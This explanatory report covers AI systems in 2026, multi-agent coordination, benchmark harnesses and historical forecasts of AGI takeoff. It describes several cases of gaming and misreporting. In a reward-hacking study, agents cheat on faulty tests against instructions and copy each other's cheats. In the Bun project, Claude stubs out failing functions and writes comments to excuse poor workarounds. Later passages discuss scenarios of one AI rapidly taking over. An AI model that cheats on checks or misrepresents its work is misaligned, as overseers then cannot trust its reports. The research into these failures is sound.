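Copying can spread bad behaviour too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with a faulty test that an agent could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw, 34 percent of agents still cheated.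 In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Testing the agents separately and adding up the results would not have predicted these rates. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and some models resisted. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a group's behaviour also depends on which models are in it.

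### Simulated specialists and generalists

The best amount of communication within a group may depend on the task and on how capable the members are. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) studied this with simple programs instead of language models. Each program controlled some of the variables in a mathematical function and tried to maximize the function's value. A generalist could interpret the actions of many other members, and a specialist could interpret few or none. The patchwork hypothesis uses "specialist" in the more usual sense of an agent with skills that the others lack.

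Meluso and colleagues tested 18 patterns of connection in groups of two to sixteen, on 30 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the pattern hardly affected performance. On tasks that required members to coordinate their decisions, denser connections improved performance by 1.6 standard deviations. When members had to find a compromise between conflicting objectives, denser connections lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, possibly because the group settled on a solution too early.

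The results also depended on how widely each agent could search. When agents could change their variables by up to 10 percent of the full range at each step, groups of eight with no connections scored 0.956 and fully connected groups scored 0.896. When agents could change them by only 0.1 percent, the fully connected groups scored higher, 0.674 to 0.628. An agent that takes tiny steps mainly needs to know which direction is uphill, and its neighbours help it work that out. For an agent that searches widely, each neighbour it takes into account adds more possibilities to consider, which makes the search harder.

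If language models behave similarly, more capable agents would benefit less from constant contact. That assumption is doubtful, because the programs in the simulations can't explain an idea, misunderstand one or invent a new way to divide up the work. The simulations also compare groups only with other groups, not with a single agent that controls all the variables, so they provide evidence about how to arrange a group but not about whether to use one.

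### Copies, short tasks and better models

Most of the teams in these experiments consisted of copies of one model, or of larger and smaller models from one company. The experiments therefore test whether agents can coordinate, but hardly test the patchwork hypothesis, which depends on agents having different abilities. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 teams of stronger and weaker models on web research. Those with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Those that debated gained 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. These were still all general models, and a fair test would need agents with different expertise, such as one in tax law and another in chemistry.

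Tests of mixed teams provide some evidence that good coordination can't make up for workers that are too weak for their part of the job. In web research, a weak orchestrator with strong workers beat a strong orchestrator with weak workers, for the models of all three companies. The opposite should happen if Ngo is right that the orchestrator does the difficult part. In programming, the result depended on what the cheap workers did. When they only explored the program for a strong lead agent, Samway and colleagues got almost half the benefit of an all-strong team for 14 percent of the extra cost. When the cheap workers wrote the code, the team did worse than the lead agent alone.

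The tasks were also short compared with most human work. Kim, Gu and colleagues' agents used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, and even twelve hours is much less than the weeks or months an engineer may spend on a project. Longer projects could favour teams, because one agent would have more material than it could keep track of, or single agents, because misunderstandings within a team would have more time to build up. Experiments this short can't show which effect is larger.

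A better model can erase a particular team's advantage. Anthropic found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did. When Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams added little on tasks that were easy for the model, because one agent already came close to the top score. They also compared their small-model teams with single GPT-5.6 Sol agents at equal cost, and the teams won on four of eight tasks. Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by then, and the result might have been different with GPT-6 Astra.

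But Samway and colleagues' teams of Sol agents still beat a lone Sol agent, so the benefit of working together may move to harder tasks as models improve. The two studies disagree on this, since Wang and colleagues saw the largest gains where lone agents rarely succeeded, while Samway and colleagues saw them on the easier programs. This is possibly because Wang's agents could call a scorer at any time, whereas ProgramBench keeps its final tests hidden, so a team that found a rare good solution might not recognise it. If that is the reason, networks of agents are most likely to overtake single agents in fields like mathematics and chip design, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and least likely to do so in work where nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right.

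## What working AI systems look like in 2026

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are general language models inside software that lets them act, keep records and start more copies of themselves. People use one agent for small jobs and sometimes dozens or thousands for large ones. Most of these projects have no control group, unlike the experiments on teams, but they are much bigger and show what developers build when they mainly want results.

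### Where the system ends

ARC-AGI-3 gives unusually direct evidence about the boundaries of an AI system, because ARC Prize ran the same model on it in two harnesses. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories into summaries (compaction).

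GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter, but the two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

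The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but it matters a great deal in the standard harness, probably because the model there has to work out much of the game again at every move. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model that does no private reasoning puts more of its working into the notes, which it gets to keep. Astra's best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

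OpenAI had noticed the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history instead raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth of the output tokens, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize replied that it avoids company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported.

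The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* wrongly credits the harness for Astra's score. The adapter only preserves what the model has already worked out. It adds no information about the games and does no reasoning. A person who forgot everything after each move except a few written notes would also play badly, but nobody would conclude that the person's intelligence was in their memory. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3 percent. Although Sol played a different set of games, the gap between the scores is too large for the harness to explain Astra's success.

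But the result is evidence against treating the weights alone as the system. Astra could not finish many of the games without somewhere to store its reasoning, so the smallest system that can play well is a model plus a memory. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This is reasonable, because deciding what to write down is a useful skill. But the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, since the human players kept their memories between moves.

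Tools extend the system further. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it used another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools, but it is still the work of one agent, just as an engineer with a computer is one engineer. Companies also sell the model and tools together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces an updated harness along with the model and credits the two together with completing web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

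The boundary is harder to draw around the system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that all ran the same internal model, which was more capable than Astra. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and message others in their own group. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. Astra then spent 17 hours formalising it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

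People did a lot of the coordination. Researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some for a proof and others for a disproof. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine also describes OpenAI's mathematicians as directing the agents. With this much human direction, the network would not meet Tomašev and colleagues' conditions for a patchwork AGI.

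Most of the work probably happened inside individual agents. They produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for around every 48,000 tokens. A single copy writing 100 tokens a second would have taken about 41 years to produce that much text. It might have needed less text, since many agents must have explored dead ends or repeated each other's work. OpenAI reports no run in which one agent had the whole budget, so it is unclear whether the proof required a group or whether the group only produced it sooner.

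The use of two models only weakly supports forecasts that AGI will first arrive as a network of specialists. Astra translated an existing proof, and there is no reason to think the stronger model could not have done this too.

### One model in many roles

Most agent products have an orchestrator, sub-agents that each do a piece of the task, and tools such as a search engine or a command line. A sub-agent usually begins with its own instructions and an almost empty context window, the text a model can work with at one time.

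Until recently the orchestrator was normally a model that decided what to do next after every result. In *dynamic workflows*, which Anthropic added to its coding product Claude Code in 2026, the model instead writes a short program for the task. Ordinary software then runs the program, which starts the sub-agents, collects their results and repeats steps until some condition holds. Anthropic's documentation describes the difference as whether the model or the program holds the plan. A plan held in a program takes up no room in the model's context window, so other text can't displace it. Hermes Agent, a rival product, has copied the design. Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow*, the instructions for the Hermes version, explains that the idea worth copying is moving the plan out of the context window rather than running more sub-agents.

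Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) gives three reasons for dividing work among sub-agents. On a long job, a single agent may stop early and report that it has finished, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review. It tends to favour its own results when checking them. It may also lose track of the original goal, because each summary of its history leaves something out. These are defects of current models, so some of the reasons for using sub-agents may disappear as models improve.

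The sub-agents can be copies of one model or different models. For example, the program can use Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet for simple questions and its stronger Opus for hard ones. The models therefore usually differ in price and general ability, whereas the patchwork hypothesis requires them to have separate areas of expertise.

The best-documented large project is the translation of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which benefits from a favorable account, but the code is public and Anthropic's own products now depend on it.

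At its busiest, the project ran 64 instances of Claude at once, in 16 groups of four. In each group, one instance wrote or corrected code, two reviewed it for faults, and the fourth applied the reviewers' suggestions. For much of the work, all of them ran a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The reviewers differed from the writer only in their instructions and what they could see. They received the changed code without the writer's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume it was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught new code that gave a piece of memory to another component to close later but released that memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but it could have crashed the program.

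Sumner mostly managed the work and did little of the coding. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the Claude instances began interfering with each other's unsaved changes. Later, when Sumner asked Claude to make everything compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. Both times, he changed the instructions rather than the code. He could judge progress because Bun already had a test suite with about a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. Willison (2026) puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original program.

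In a smaller project, Andreas Kling, who leads development of the Ladybird web browser, used both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to move part of its JavaScript engine to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Willison, 2026), published in February 2026, quoted him describing the work as "human-directed, not autonomous code generation". Kling decided what to translate, so the two companies' agents did not have to divide the work themselves. The engine was also a convenient choice because it already had extensive tests.

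Instances of one model organised themselves without prompting during an OpenAI evaluation in 2026. Ananthaswamy (2026) discusses the episode in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*.

These projects look much more like the firm of copies that Dwarkesh Patel described than like a patchwork of different specialists. Any Claude instance on the Bun project could have taken any of the roles. The division of labour still helped, since a reviewer who has not seen the writer's reasoning is less likely to accept its mistakes. But one company or one person controlled each project, so they can't show what happens when agents with different owners trade. The patchwork hypothesis is largely about that situation, and evidence for the hypothesis would be scattered across many companies' private records.

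### How even the abilities are

Astra's published scores range from 97.6 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society's comparison also lists 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Each test's designers decide how hard it is, so these scores alone do not prove that Astra is jagged and need to be compared with how people do on the same tasks. Very few people could solve even one of those FrontierMath problems. Millions of people use ordinary computer programs all day, yet Astra failed more than a quarter of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0.

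GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to be a much clearer case in July 2026. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the result both incredibly good and incredibly bad. Three weeks later, OpenAI showed that the harness had caused part of the weakness. Even with its reasoning retained, however, Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, below the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimates at about 48 percent.

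By September that gap had closed. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could complete the games. An obvious weakness in one model is therefore a poor guide to how the next will perform, and it may partly reflect the test setup.

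In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects it to do best where answers can be checked, and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. The large projects of 2026 fit this pattern. A proof checker could confirm the Navier–Stokes result, and tests covered most of Bun's behaviour. That doesn't show that Astra would fail at other kinds of task, since people also choose to publicise the projects whose success is easiest to demonstrate.

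In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel object to placing such systems on a single scale from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. There are many goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count, so two equally sensible weightings could rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

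A small example shows how this works. Suppose a system scores 98 percent in mathematics and 41 percent in office work, and an imaginary person scores 5 and 80 percent. If mathematics has weight *w* and office work has weight 1 − *w*, the system ranks above the person when

0.98*w* + 0.41(1 − *w*) > 0.05*w* + 0.80(1 − *w*)

which is true when *w* is greater than about 0.30. Someone who thinks mathematics should count for a fifth of general intelligence would put the person ahead, and someone who thinks it should count for half would put the system ahead.

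Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that human ability is an arbitrary standard. People find language easy, but they have small working memories, calculate slowly and can't sense electric fields in water. AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make, sometimes within one subject. If so, an AI that fails at something obvious could still have outstanding general intelligence. An excellent IQ test result would also reveal little about an AI's other abilities, because the link between IQ scores and those abilities has been studied in people.

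This is a strong argument against a single number, but it does not make all comparisons arbitrary. A system that is at least as good as another at every task, and better at some, ranks higher under any weighting, so an AI that beat people at everything would rank above them. The ranking depends on the weighting when each is better at some tasks, as people and AI are now, and the first AGI is likely to appear while that is still true.

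The argument also does not support the claim that Astra is AGI in the sense of being able to do the full range of human cognitive tasks. Toby Walsh's search for things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't is a fair test of that claim, even if it is a poor test of general intelligence as the two philosophers define it. Weaknesses also matter in practice, because an agent that does nine steps of a job well but can't do the tenth still needs a person to finish it.

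### Memory and learning

Current agents can learn quickly while they work, but they normally store what they learn in text rather than in their weights. Astra, for example, kept notes on the ARC games in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects and the rules it had found. One entry, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", described a planned series of changes to two moving parts.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that learns new games in much the same way using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. The agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files, which remain available when its context window fills up. Nobody trains the model's weights on the test games. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3,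 using a single graphics processor for nine hours.

An agent can store a lesson in several places, each with its own weakness.

| Place | How long the lesson lasts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Until the window fills up | Limited space |
| Compaction summary | For the rest of a long task | Details drop out |
| Files and written rules | Across separate tasks | They hold only what somebody put into words |
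| Weights | Until the next update | Ordinary use doesn't normally change them |

Developers are making the first three work better. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) describes a paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors that won a prize in the 2026 ARC competition. Their method gives a model a complete record of everything it has seen and done and lets it search the record with code, which can recover details that a summary would have lost. According to a guide by Ken Huang, some products also let a sub-agent keep a folder of notes from one conversation to the next. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to go through a user's last fifty sessions, find recurring corrections and turn them into written rules for future sessions.

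Every copy of a model can use a written lesson at once. When Claude began writing long comments to excuse poor workarounds in Bun, Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, telling them to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. That one change reached all the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This is a simple version of the shared learning that Patel expects in an automated firm.

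Developers do change a model's weights, but in separate training runs. During the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI replaced the agents' model with a further-trained version as soon as one was ready. From the outside, the group became more capable partway through its work, but this was closer to replacing staff with better-educated people than to staff learning on the job.

It is unclear how much an agent can learn by keeping written notes. Astra's results show that a model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a small unfamiliar world from less experience than most people need. They don't show that a year of notes would make it as useful as an employee with a year's experience, and Hendrycks and colleagues would still regard such notes as a workaround. A company may not care that the agent relies on notes if it does the work.

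### How close the developers are

No company is far ahead of all the others in publicly available models. On ARC Prize's list of results, OpenAI scored 99.95 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a model dated 2 September 2026. Google scored 97.46 percent with one dated 13 October, and Anthropic scored 97.72 percent with one dated 9 November. Google therefore came within three percentage points of OpenAI after about six weeks, and Anthropic did so after about ten.

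Scores dropped steeply below these three companies. xAI's best score on the list was 10.05 percent, from September, and DeepSeek's was 5.81 percent, from October. The list does not give the harness for each score, so part of the drop may come from differences in set-up. The gap was smaller on earlier tests. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles instead of games, DeepSeek scored 78.1 percent and the leading models scored about 95 percent.

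Even the order of the leaders depends on the harness. Faisal reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with its adapter but 70.3 percent in the standard harness, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5 to 49.8 percent. The three models score almost the same with their makers' software but are more than 30 points apart without it. Fable may be better than its rivals at selecting what to record, which matters much less when the harness keeps everything.

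ARC Prize's list also gives a rough idea of the gap between closed and open-weight models. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and its best ARC-AGI-2 score, from October, was below the 89.2 percent that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 reached in June. DeepSeek was therefore more than four months behind on that one test.

Good engineering can make up for some of that delay. Frieder's system used a version of Alibaba's Qwen that he had compressed to run on limited hardware. It scored 75.56 percent, far above any DeepSeek score on ARC Prize's own list. The two figures come from different sets of games, and Frieder also gave some submissions extra training, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, a group that can't train a leading model can build a good harness around a free one. An earlier prizewinner in the same competition used a small open-source model that treated each game as a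 programming problem (ARC Prize, 2026).

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. On 28 August, before launching Astra, OpenAI began training the model that solved Navier–Stokes, which it considered significantly more capable than Astra. Anyone who judged OpenAI's lead by its public products in September would have missed this model, and could not have known whether rivals had similar ones. The public evidence fits well with the forecast that several developers would reach AGI within months of each other, but the gap between their unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the public one.

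### Costs behind the present designs

The systems of 2026 show which designs are practical at current prices, and prices can change quickly. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running another copy is comparatively cheap, so a developer with a large job has good reason to use one model in many roles. If companies could train a strong specialist model for a few dollars, they might use specialists instead.

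The Bun project also depended on providers charging much less for tokens the system had already processed and stored than for new ones. Its agents wrote 690 million tokens but reread 72 billion stored ones, more than a hundred for each token they wrote. Without that discount, giving 64 agents their own copies of so much shared material would have been far less attractive. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* warns that such runs still use considerably more of a customer's allowance than an ordinary session.

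Cheaper computing could favour either a single agent or a large group of agents. If models could handle a whole project in one context window without losing track of the goal, a single agent could do much of what sub-agents do now. Lower prices would also make it easier to run a million agents on one problem. Nobody has yet built systems at those prices, so current systems can't show which effect will be stronger.

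A cheap and reliable way to update a model's weights during ordinary work might change the form the first AGI takes. Copies that did different jobs would become less alike, so a firm that started with copies of one model could end up with several different models.

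## Historical comparisons used to predict the speed of arrival

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so people who want to predict its speed look to earlier events that might resemble one. They mostly use the same few examples: the evolution of humans from apes, the beginnings of farming and industry, and sudden advances in technology such as the atomic bomb. They broadly agree on what happened in each case but disagree about which parts AI will repeat.

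### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how quickly AGI would arrive on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means that one AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, quotes Yudkowsky as expecting "a fast, local increase in capability". He expected this to take weeks or hours, after which the AI would quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop.

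Hanson objected mainly to the word "local". In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that even a spectacular improvement to one part of a complex system usually improves the whole only slightly. Most useful improvements are small and come more from the people who build and use things than from research laboratories. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve the most smoothly. He thought it unlikely that a single machine would soon go through a series of breakthroughs within a week, without anyone noticing, and then take over the world.

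But Hanson thought the overall change could be fast. He thought the best chance of human-level machines within a century was to copy human brains in software, after which the economy might double every few weeks. He expected the gains to be spread across the economy.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights into intelligence to matter most, while Hanson expected ability to depend on a large amount of accumulated content, such as knowledge and specialised methods. One project could get far ahead on its own if it had a crucial insight, but if it needed a lot of content, it would have to gather or trade for it, and its rivals could do the same.

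Both Hanson and Yudkowsky can cite language models as evidence. One fairly simple training method produced ability in many fields, which counts against Hanson's view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a long exchange with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky says that the breadth of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, refutes Hanson, and that events went further in this direction than he had predicted. But the models got most of their knowledge from human writing, which looks a lot like the accumulated content that Hanson considers important. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagree about which of them was more accurate. There is support for Hanson on the importance of human content, and for Yudkowsky on whether developers would reuse each other's systems, since they mostly train new ones.

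Hanson looks better than Yudkowsky on whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's rivals were matching its public results within weeks or months. Yudkowsky did not have such short leads in mind, though insights could still be important, since rivals may be copying them quickly.

### From apes to people

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that people have, but less than 10 percent of the effect on the world. The 95 percent is rhetorical rather than measured. Because the genes changed so little, he infers, as Byrnes does, that some small change to an ape's brain opened up a huge range of fields at once. Evolution selected the human brain for tasks like chipping handaxes, yet it also lets people build nuclear reactors.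 If such small changes exist, AI researchers might find one too.

Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for science, technology or passing on knowledge, because a chimpanzee's survival depends little on them. Simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. Evolution also doesn't favor changes for their future benefits, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain much less from shared knowledge than the group does. The trait under selection tends to change gradually, while other traits can change very suddenly. AI developers select directly for usefulness, so he expects it to improve gradually.

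This is a good reply, but it depends on two assumptions that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* examines. One is that simple changes really would have made apes much better at culture. The value of culture may instead jump by itself once a species can copy accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the average chain of learners has a length of

1 / (1 − *p*)

If a species copies behavior correctly 90 percent of the time, its chains of copying average 10 steps, counting the step that fails. The average rises to 20 steps at 95 percent accuracy and 100 at 99 percent. A steady improvement in memory or attention could therefore produce a sudden improvement in culture, even if evolution had been selecting for culture all along.

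The other assumption is that people will not overlook simple and powerful changes to their AI systems. They have overlooked such changes before, when much of the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version. Developers also train models on what they can measure and hope that the skills carry over to other tasks, so they may select for usefulness less directly than Christiano supposes. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the two assumptions rough probabilities of 50 and 30 percent.

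The human jump may also have been peculiar to evolution. Nearly everything an individual animal learns is lost when it dies, and natural selection makes only one small adjustment per generation. Culture let people keep some of that learning. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learned survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training already keeps what the model learns, so developers have no comparable loss to eliminate. There may be a smaller loss, since agents still depend on notes to retain what they learn, and a good method of continual learning might have a similar but modest effect.

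The comparison is also a poor guide to dates. Yudkowsky treats the last 10,000 years as a very short time for evolution and equates them with about a month of AI development, but there is no particular reason to use that ratio. People also had modern brains long before they farmed or wrote, so in human history a sudden gain in potential took a long time to produce results, though software that can copy itself might not face the same delay.

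### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's own forecast comes from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated the growth of world output over two million years as a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. He combined an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

where *a* controls how abruptly the new mode takes over. With *a* = 1 the two simply add up, a larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

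| Growth mode | Doubling time if modes simply add up | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

In the preferred model, the transition to industry is still under way, so industry's doubling time is shorter than any yet observed. The simpler model needs an extra growth mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, to describe the slow start of the Industrial Revolution.

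Hanson's preferred model implies that the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks if a new growth mode brought as large a speedup as the earlier ones did. He thinks only something that replaces human labour could have such an effect, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines no cleverer than people would be enough if factories could make them faster than parents can raise children, at a cost that keeps falling.

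The timing is much less certain. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and seven in the farming era. It has already doubled about ten times since industry began, which would make a new mode overdue. Hanson treats the growth of animal brains as an even earlier mode, in which brain size doubled 16 times. If the industrial era lasts that many doublings, the next transition would come in the 2070s. He also tested his models on data up to 1900. The simple model predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model did worse mainly because it got the date of a transition wrong.

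Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, and the early figures are mostly population estimates converted into output. A researcher in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* doubts that fancy mathematics adds much to verbal argument when the data are so bad. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has published a different reading of the same history, with no separate modes and a tendency for larger economies to grow faster. In models of this kind, output reaches infinity on a definite date. Hanson's best fit to one put that date in 2004, and he cites a 1960 paper on population whose title gives a date that has also passed, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026".

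Past growth modes are also weaker evidence than Hanson suggests for his view that the whole world would advance together. The few communities that first took up farming grew until they made up most of humanity, although their neighbours had centuries to copy them. A country that joins a new growth mode a year late falls about 5 percent behind if output doubles every 15 years, but falls behind by a factor of about 130,000, or 17 doublings, if it doubles every three weeks. No small region could keep up such growth alone for a year, but even a few months' delay would leave latecomers far behind. A fast new mode could therefore give one project or country the kind of lead that Yudkowsky predicted, even if the mode began as Hanson predicted.

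### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group updated until 2020, is the most thorough attempt to count sudden jumps in technology. Its researchers measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a machine's performance had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600, and a new machine reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in 5 years. The researchers would count this as a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

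AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The researchers deliberately looked for technologies that might have jumped, so 12 of 38, or 32 percent, is closer to an upper limit than to a typical rate. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate survey that found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It suggests that perhaps a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, or 8 percent of the technologies surveyed.

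Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. They include the first Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the atomic bomb and a new kind of superconductor. Grace (2020), who led the work, found that in several of these cases a technology had to pass a threshold in one respect before its progress in another mattered. Aeroplanes got steadily faster after 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When they did so in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest ships, a jump of 351 years.

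The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, weight for weight. Chemical explosives had taken roughly a thousand years to go from about half the power of TNT to twice its power. Physicists had found a new source of energy, the reaction needed a minimum amount of material, and the government spent a vast sum very quickly. Yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

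Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as size, than in measures closer to what people wanted from it. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. This supports Christiano, because developers will be working hard on overall usefulness. But jumps tended to come with lasting changes in speed. Of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

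Whether something counts as a jump can also depend on the curve a researcher expects. The *Great Eastern*, a very large steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But growth in ship size had been accelerating, and on an accelerating curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more. This is limited evidence that progress is smooth, because AI changes so fast that a jump worth three years of progress, which AI Impacts would not have counted, could be the difference between a useful assistant and a system that works alone. In chess, a single point that was four years ahead of the trend caught Grace's attention. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts concluded that a large jump was unlikely by default and that the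 arguments for treating AGI as an exception were unconvincing, though not decisively so.

### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would change the world almost as much. The most powerful AI would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed, so a "slow" takeoff means AI has large effects earlier.

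Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even that would be much faster than normal growth, since doubling in four years takes about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 or 4 percent that Christiano gave as normal in 2021. Historically, before output first doubled within a given number of years, it had usually already doubled over a period four times as long. According to AI Impacts, the only exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably at some point in the six thousand years before that. By this standard, the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, but the spread of farming may not have been.

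Most of the essay answers reasons to expect a jump. Yudkowsky went through it section by section in 2021.

| Reason to expect a jump | Christiano's answer | Yudkowsky's reply |
|---|---|---|
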